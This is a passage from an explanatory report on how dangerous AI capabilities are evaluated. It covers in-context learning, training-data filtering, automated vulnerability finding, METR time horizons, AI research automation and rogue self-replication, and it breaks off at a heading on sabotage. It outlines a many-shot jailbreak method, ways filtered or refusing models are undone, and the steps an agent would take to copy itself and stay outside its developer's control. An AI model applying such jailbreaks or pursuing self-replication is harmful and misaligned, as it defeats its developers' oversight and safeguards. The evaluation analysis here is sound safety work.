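| Whole book, word list and extra sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the improvement. When the researchers added word-by-word grammatical labels to the examples, the score for translating into Kalamang rose to 33.7, almost as high as with the whole book. They conclude that the model did not make effective use of the explanations when translating. That seems right when the examples are also present, but the explanations alone roughly doubled the scores.

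A million-token window was less important here than it first appeared. The useful part of the book would have fit in the 100,000-token window that Claude 2 had in July 2023. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the same test, works with an extract of about 50,000 tokens and 375 sentence pairs. The choice of model mattered more. With only the book's examples in the prompt, which fit easily in both models' windows, Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.7 translating into Kalamang and Gemini scored 30.8.

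When translating into Kalamang, a small translation model fine-tuned on the same sentences scored within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book. The long prompt worked about as well as a training run, so people who have documents but no experience training models can give a model new skills this way.

Models can make only limited use of new material in a prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that longer sequences did not help models predict what came next in artificial patterns they had to learn from the prompt. Even the best-scoring Kalamang translations are far from fluent.

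### Removing knowledge from training data

Developers can make a model less dangerous by removing hazardous material from its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading AI companies already do some filtering. Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models because anyone can download and fine-tune them, which can quickly undo trained refusals.

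*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering training data works by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one version of a quiz about biology related to weapons. Fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text did not fully restore the missing knowledge.

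The filtered models could still use the knowledge when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety research, likewise warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may acquire it through online search.

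The questions were deliberately easy to answer from the abstract, even for non-experts. The result shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading and reporting hazardous facts, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could combine papers, notice an error in a protocol or plan an experiment. Those tasks would require much more of the background understanding that filtering might remove.

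Another method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down on a chosen topic. It made models much worse at answering the biology questions, even when the prompt included the abstract. But no model that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Outsiders may not be able to fine-tune a model as freely if it runs only on the developer's servers. Because a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt, the developer could train it without hazardous knowledge and give trusted researchers access to a database that supplies it.

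Removing knowledge from a model more thoroughly doesn't necessarily prevent the model from learning it from a prompt. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. Restoring that knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. This protects much better against attackers who retrain the model, but an attacker who puts a paper in the prompt doesn't need to restore anything in the weights.

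Filtering training data also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, and found that prompts with a few bad examples could still jailbreak them. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but need no specific knowledge to be rude or comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

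A test without documents can badly underestimate what a model can do with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash could barely translate Kalamang without documents, but its scores roughly quadrupled when it had the full set of materials. Similarly, a poor score on a biology quiz shows that a filtered model has not memorised the answers, but the model might still be useful to someone with a folder of papers or a search tool. Evaluators need to run the test with and without documents, using material that the actor in the threat model could plausibly obtain.

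### What if the attacker already has the documents?

One objection is that someone who already has the hazardous documents gains little from a model that repeats their contents. O'Brien and colleagues raise a version of this, noting that a person could use a search tool directly and that the model would probably add only limited help. The objection seems mostly right for their own test, since a non-expert with the abstract could answer the questions too.

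This argument is much less convincing for material that is hard to use. The Kalamang grammar is a technical description written for linguists, and most people given all 500 pages could not translate a sentence that afternoon. Gemini 1.5 could, though imperfectly, as soon as the text was in its prompt. A model could similarly help an attacker who has hundreds of papers but lacks the time or training to work out which of them matter. It would help less if the attacker's main difficulty were practical, as it may have been for the novices in the laboratory trial, whom mid-2025 models did not significantly help.

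The objection also applies only weakly to many-shot jailbreaking, because an attacker doesn't need examples of the information they want. Anil and colleagues tried to get deceptive content out of Claude 2.0 using examples from other categories. Examples about discrimination alone didn't work, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. The model that writes the examples also doesn't have to be as capable as the target. Someone with a weak model that never refuses could in principle use its examples to extract knowledge that only a stronger model has.

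Evaluators can measure how much a model adds to a set of documents by giving two groups of people the same papers and the same amount of time, letting only one group use the model, and comparing the results. If the group without the model also lacked the papers, the comparison would credit the model with information that came from the papers. Testing the model without the papers would miss whatever it could have learned from them.

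## What changes when a model can work on a whole codebase?

A line of code is roughly ten tokens, so a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines. Many useful programs are smaller than that. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of 24 open-source projects from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. At ten tokens a line, two of them are small enough for a 200,000-token window and eleven for a million-token one. The largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines and would fill the longer window 49 times. The Linux kernel, with tens of millions of lines, would fill it several hundred times.

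### Loading the code or searching it

A model can fit a small project in its context window and reason about all of it together. On a large project, an agent has to search for names and phrases, open the passages that look relevant, and keep notes on what it has ruled out. A larger window still helps because the agent can compare more files at once and needs to summarise its work less often.

Searching code for the relevant lines can work better than loading whole files, even when the files would fit in the context window. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. The model had to find a flaw in a real project, prove it with an input that crashed the program, and repair it. It succeeded on 5.4% of tasks in OpenHands, which tends to load whole files, and 10.6% in Claude Code, which searches for the relevant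 lines. OpenHands also filled the context much faster and cost more, though the scaffolds differ in other ways too.

### Why single functions are not enough

In a program that opens pictures, code in one file might read a picture's width, code in a second file pass the number along, and code in a third copy the pixels into a fixed-size block of memory. If nothing checks the width, an oversized picture can overwrite neighbouring memory and perhaps give an attacker control of the program. Each file looks reasonable on its own, so to find the flaw, a reader has to know that the width comes from an untrusted source, that nothing checks it along the way, and that the memory block is too small for some pictures.

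A flaw's cause can also predate the danger by years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's model found in the video software FFmpeg. A programming choice from 2003 became dangerous only when someone reorganised the code in 2010, and reviewers and automated tools then missed the flaw for 16 years. In another case, Anthropic reports that Claude found no flaw in the document software GhostScript until it read the project's change history, which led it to one.

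Early tests left out most of the work involved in searching a whole codebase. PrimeVul, a collection of about 7,000 flaws, tests models on single functions. A function alone often doesn't show whether an attacker's input can reach it, or whether a check elsewhere makes it safe. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player attacks a target built for a contest to obtain a hidden string. The player knows that a flaw exists and usually has little code to search. A model that could find one faulty line among half a million might therefore have looked no more dangerous on these tests than one that couldn't.

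### Planted flaws and known flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether systems built around language models could find and repair flaws in real projects without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most newly written so that the models could not have seen them in training.

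Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams in the semifinal a year earlier had found 37%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The average cost was $152 per successful task, which could be finding a flaw, repairing one, or correctly judging someone else's bug report. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models.

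Much of the work was conventional. On the same projects, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many varied inputs until something crashes. It found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. The teams found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly thanks to language models, but 15 of those were in challenges that directed the systems to a recent change in the code. Changes containing planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long, or about 14,000 tokens. The final is therefore good evidence that models could reason about how a suspicious change connects to the rest of a project, but weaker evidence that they could search a large project without hints.

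Google had already announced in November 2024 that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error that nobody had planted. The error was in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and Big Sleep found it before the faulty code reached an official release. Here too, the researchers gave the agent recent code changes as a starting point and asked it to look for related problems. By August 2025, Google had reported 20 flaws that Big Sleep found in open-source software, after a human expert checked each report.

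*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from 1,507 flaws that developers of 188 real projects had already fixed. The median project has 387,491 lines, or nearly four million tokens. An agent gets the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one, so a program can grade the attempt.

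The best score in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. GPT-5 had scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning, so more reasoning nearly tripled its score without any change in the window. Scores then rose quickly with later models. *CyberGym*, a web page that collects Anthropic's results, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports 66.6% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. *CyberGym Benchmark* reports that a Microsoft system combining several models had reached 88.45% by May 2026.

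The description makes the task much easier. Without it, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. Shi and colleagues withheld all hints in their test, which now covers 920 flaws in projects with a median length of 613,227 lines. On an initial set of 615 flaws, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% when it received an input that triggered the crash, but completed only 19.2% of tasks when it had to find the flaw itself. GPT-5.4 later completed 65.9% of the full set under the same limits, but only 22.2% of its attempts also fixed the flaw the researchers had in mind, so it had apparently found a different flaw in most of its successes.

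The most recent scores come from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which has 60 tasks that require triggering a flaw without a description of it and 56 that require repairing one. On 5 November 2026, a model called Wonder led with 80.4%, using about 12.5 million tokens and costing $3.66 per test. GPT-6 Sol followed with 78.0% at $1.34 per test, and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at $0.05. These scores average both kinds of task, so the success rate at finding flaws may be lower.

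### Flaws nobody knew about

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source software (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). Two months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands more, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

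The researchers used a simple scaffold. They put a project in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a flaw, and started each of many parallel runs from a different file. No single run had to fit the whole project in its context window. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and the researchers attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns* describes how GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 later found some of the same flaws by working through code in pieces. Their task was easier because the testers had chosen projects they knew contained a serious flaw, but the result is further evidence that a whole project needn't fit in the window.

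Finding a flaw is much easier than turning it into a working attack. On Anthropic's internal test of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two least serious categories and took full control of ten targets. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 such crashes and took control of none. The gap was wider on known flaws in the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the Firefox test covered 50 flaws in one component, with five attempts at each. An evaluation that counted only crashes would have shown a roughly twofold improvement and missed most of the increase in danger.

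Independent checks confirmed that most of the reviewed findings were real, though many were less serious than the model had judged. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's May 2026 update on its programme to secure important software, reports that reviewers, mostly from outside firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. The 90.6% figure is somewhat generous, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as real. Help Net Security reports that in a set of 27 findings, the model overstated the severity of 13 and understated the severity of one.

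The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in May that Mythos might be a little better than earlier tools, but not enough to make a significant difference to code analysis. That may not hold for software in general, because curl is heavily tested and many other projects get far less scrutiny.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests whether a model can build a large program. It includes 25 existing programs that models have to rebuild without seeing the original code. The model can run the original program, read its documentation and study example inputs. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees while working.

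Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they did not strictly complete the task. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release in June 2026 with 56%, but that every model failed the most complex programs. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Clark (2026).

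At ten tokens a line, gotree's code would be only 160,000 tokens long. The record of writing and testing it can be much longer, so the scaffold uses compaction to let the agent continue working. Epoch AI now allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt on its leaderboard. MirrorCode doesn't measure harm directly, but a model that can build and debug a program of this size could also build substantial software for an attacker. Models have probably seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI considers memorisation unlikely to explain most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised.

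### Repairs and proofs

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers for this reason. Repairing a flaw also seems easier for models than finding one, at least when they already have an input that triggers the flaw.

Automatic tests overstate how good the repairs are. Zhang and colleagues had two agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair the flaws from the DARPA final, and two experts reviewed every repair that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 repairs from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did or introduced a new fault. The models cost about $341 in total, and the expert review took two person-weeks.

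Human work now limits how quickly flaws are fixed. In April 2026, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic also said it had confirmed many flaws that it lacked the capacity to report. Finished repairs create a risk too, because anyone who compares the old and new code can find the flaw. Mythos Preview turned some publicly known flaws into working attacks in under a day, for less than $2,000 each. Users who install updates slowly may therefore be more exposed after a flaw becomes public.

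Formal verification could protect software more thoroughly than testing. It proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found flaws that had gone undetected for years.

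The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are too long for any person to read in full. Nobody needs to, because, as *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains, a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The seL4 proof establishes much more about what its program does, so the line counts don't measure the relative difficulty of the two projects.

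EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one kind of computer. Within those limits, the programs cannot crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks, though they could still have other faults, such as showing private data to the wrong user. The proofs rule out a large class of serious flaws in the code they cover, which searching for individual flaws cannot do.

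### What a test of the danger has to include

Evaluations need real repositories, because a short extract removes the search that makes the task hard. They should also cover more than one type of flaw. CyberGym and the test by Shi and colleagues use memory errors in C and C++ programs, which sanitizers (tools that check for such errors as a program runs) can detect automatically. A missing permission check may let a stranger read someone's medical records without crashing the program, so these benchmarks would not count it.

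The flaws also need to be absent from the training data. Wang and colleagues compared flaws published before and after each model's training cutoff and found no statistically significant difference in success. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference either, although GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, which could be chance or a real effect. CyberBench uses flaws from after CyberGym's collection period, which ended in April 2025, but models released in late 2026 may have been trained on some of them.

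Previously unknown flaws avoid that problem, but nobody knows how many others the model missed, so the evaluator can't calculate a success rate. Planted flaws provide a known total but are somewhat artificial. A good evaluation would use both. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of their reports on previously unknown flaws that haven't been fixed yet. Once the flaws are fixed, they can release the reports, and anyone can check that the text existed when the fingerprints were published.

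Evaluators then have to establish whether each reported flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, and how much control it would give them. Five of the 13 bug reports in the DARPA final were false, to test whether systems would reject them. The final also included projects with no planted flaw. Refusals can also make a model's score understate its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% on CyberBench, where refusals count as failures, and 74.6% in an entry labelled "CVP". The label probably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals access for legitimate work.

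The cost per finding should include the runs that found nothing. The run that discovered the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. If a search at that price yielded 40 findings that the model rated serious, and reviewers confirmed 62% of them, each confirmed flaw would cost about $800, not counting the reviewers' pay. Many criminals could afford that, as could many companies that want to find the flaws first.

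## How long a task can an AI agent finish, and which threats does that raise?

Anthropic divided its search for flaws in OpenBSD among a thousand separate runs. Some dangerous work is harder to divide because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. An agent that rents a server under a false name, installs a copy of itself and keeps the copy running has to complete these steps in sequence. METR measures how long a task agents can finish by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

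### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts by timing contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times for a task, an expert usually estimates its length.

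Models then attempt the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. METR runs each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. Afterwards it checks whether the limits were too tight, since that can shorten the measured horizon. People also review suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. In the form that METR uses, slightly rearranged, the probability *p* that a model completes a task of length *t* is:

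*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any probability:

*t* = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Suppose a model's 50% horizon *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 0.5. For an 80% horizon, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25 and the exponent 1/*β* is 2, so the horizon is a sixteenth of 16 hours, or one hour. If *β* were 1, the 80% horizon would be four hours. With *β* at 0.5, the model would still complete one in three tasks that take a person 64 hours, but its 99% horizon would be about six seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this example, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

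Which time horizon matters for a threat depends on the consequences of failure. A criminal who can retry an attack unnoticed may need only a 50% chance of success or less, while an agent that gets shut down after its first mistake needs much better odds. Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Three independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs.

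The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. The horizon also doesn't measure how much text a task involves. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, nor a search for a few facts in 10 million words, because many agents could share the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A longer context window helps an agent remember what it has tried, but horizons have also grown while window size stayed the same. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had 200,000-token windows, and METR estimated their horizons at about two hours and more than five hours, respectively.

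### How fast horizons have grown

METR's original paper found in March 2025 that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (165 on the old suite) and every 89 days since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

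| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
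| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first five rows are January's figures. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

By then, the suite could barely measure the best models. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR had guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and the lengths of many of those were guesses. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

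On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its task suite, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

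Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

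Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. A week-long horizon therefore seems to apply mainly to work with a clear test of success.

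### How reliable are the numbers?

People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Because the data are so noisy, the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated. Barry's rough correction would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

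The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes, which made the curve shallower. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Across a range of reasonable curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2.

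Barry concluded that most reasonable choices produce horizons within METR's published intervals. He considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, since it can often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The intervals already account for this. Critics have asked why METR doesn't add more long tasks. Its researchers reply that they are working on it, but such tasks are expensive and hard to design, and few jobs lasting more than 16 hours are fully self-contained.

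Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question whether equal jumps on METR's chart mean equal progress. They reanalysed results from 26 models on the 228 tasks, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than a standard logistic curve did, on all 12 of their measures.

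They do not dispute the exponential trend, and the flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. But they see no reason to expect tasks longer than those in the suite to follow the same pattern, so a rise from one week to ten weeks may not mean the same thing as the rise from four hours to forty hours did.

The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error equals a little over four months of progress. Even if the exact horizons are wrong,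 evaluators should still expect models to reach a given task length soon after the charted date.

### Long tasks with a simulated user

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests longer projects by grouping 138 tasks into 32 scenarios of one to five tasks each, most of them in software development and research. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku in five stages, each adding features to the last. If the work scores below 60%, another model, playing the user, lists the requirements the agent missed and lets it try again.

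Li and colleagues say that a scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. Their results range from 21 to 105 rounds of tool calls and from 1.2 million to 4.1 million tokens. These figures are total token budgets, although the paper's subtitle refers to million-token contexts. GPT-5.2 used 3.4 million tokens over 89 rounds, or about 38,000 a round.

GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, at 56.5%, and the best open model, GLM-4.6, scored 38.6%. Feedback greatly helped some models. GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 28.1% with one round of feedback to 53.1% with two, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. An attacker who can check a model's work and point out mistakes may therefore accomplish much more with it than the model could alone.

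The scaffold also affected scores. On ten of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the researchers' own scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's. Kimi K2 Thinking did worse in Anthropic's scaffold, so a strong attacker would choose a different one for each model. METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found no significant difference, perhaps because METR's tasks are more self-contained.

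### Automating AI research

If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has good tests or safeguards for them. Agents that reliably finish tasks of a few hours can contribute by writing code and running experiments while people decide what to try. Replacing the researchers entirely would take agents that can manage projects lasting weeks or months and judge early which ones are worth continuing.

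METR's *RE-Bench* tests part of this work with open-ended machine-learning problems. Five of them are in the time-horizon suite, and scores on four rose sharply between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two and a half months apart. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, and from 25% to 86% on predicting how a model's performance changes with its size and training. Without the suite's public tasks, which include all five from *RE-Bench*, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have been about 7 hours instead of 12. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The *RE-Bench* problems require the model to improve a measurable result, so they provide little evidence about whether it can choose a good research question.

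OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, three times the cost of an eight-hour day at METR's assumed rate of $100 an hour.

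These results are much weaker than METR's chart would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates on METR's scale for the same models. The METR-scale estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Other ratios Naam gives imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the METR-scale figures from a general index of benchmark scores. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

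A large gap between METR's results and performance in real research is still plausible, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while real research depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of a company's code. METR compares a two-hour task in its suite to what a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might finish the same task much faster, so the model's horizon would be shorter if measured in that employee's hours.

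Even so, agents with short horizons may already be speeding up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential company evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

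Together, these results suggest that models have partly automated AI research but cannot run it alone. People can check the agents' work and discard the failures, so a success rate of 46% is enough to save a lot of time. The most useful tests for this threat would measure the overall rate of progress as well as the longest task a model can finish.

### Acquiring resources and copying itself

An agent could also become dangerous by surviving outside its developer's control. It would have to obtain a copy of its weights, rent or steal computers, install the copy, and earn or steal enough money to keep it running. A skilled person could do several of these steps in hours, but the agent would then have to stay online for weeks or months while companies closed its accounts and investigators looked for its servers.

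*RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the steps of self-replication separately. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour, so these results are poor evidence about models that can finish a week's work.

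An evaluator who wants to know how long a copy of such an agent would survive has to let it run and record when it fails, because METR's curve is not enough to estimate this. In the earlier example, the model completed 80% of one-hour tasks. If its risk of failure were the same in every hour, it would complete only about 3% of 16-hour tasks (0.8 to the power of 16), but the figure on the curve is 50%. Agents that get through the first hour may be less likely to fail later, or the first hour of a long task may be easier than a typical one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that end-of-task results can distinguish these explanations only if the start of a long task resembles a short one. That assumption failed in a controlled experiment with two open models, though the experiment did not involve agents.

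METR calls this threat rogue replication and has assessed it alongside the automation of AI research. Both could occur before a model's public release, so METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extrapolated trends to try to put an upper limit on the risk from further development over the next six months. METR had earlier judged that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to make either threat possible without a dramatic break in the trend.

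Forecasts like this depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 173 minutes on its older suite in November 2025. Six months later, the horizon would be about five hours if it doubled every seven months, and about nine hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Three months after the November measurement, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, although the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours.

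### Sabotage spread over many steps

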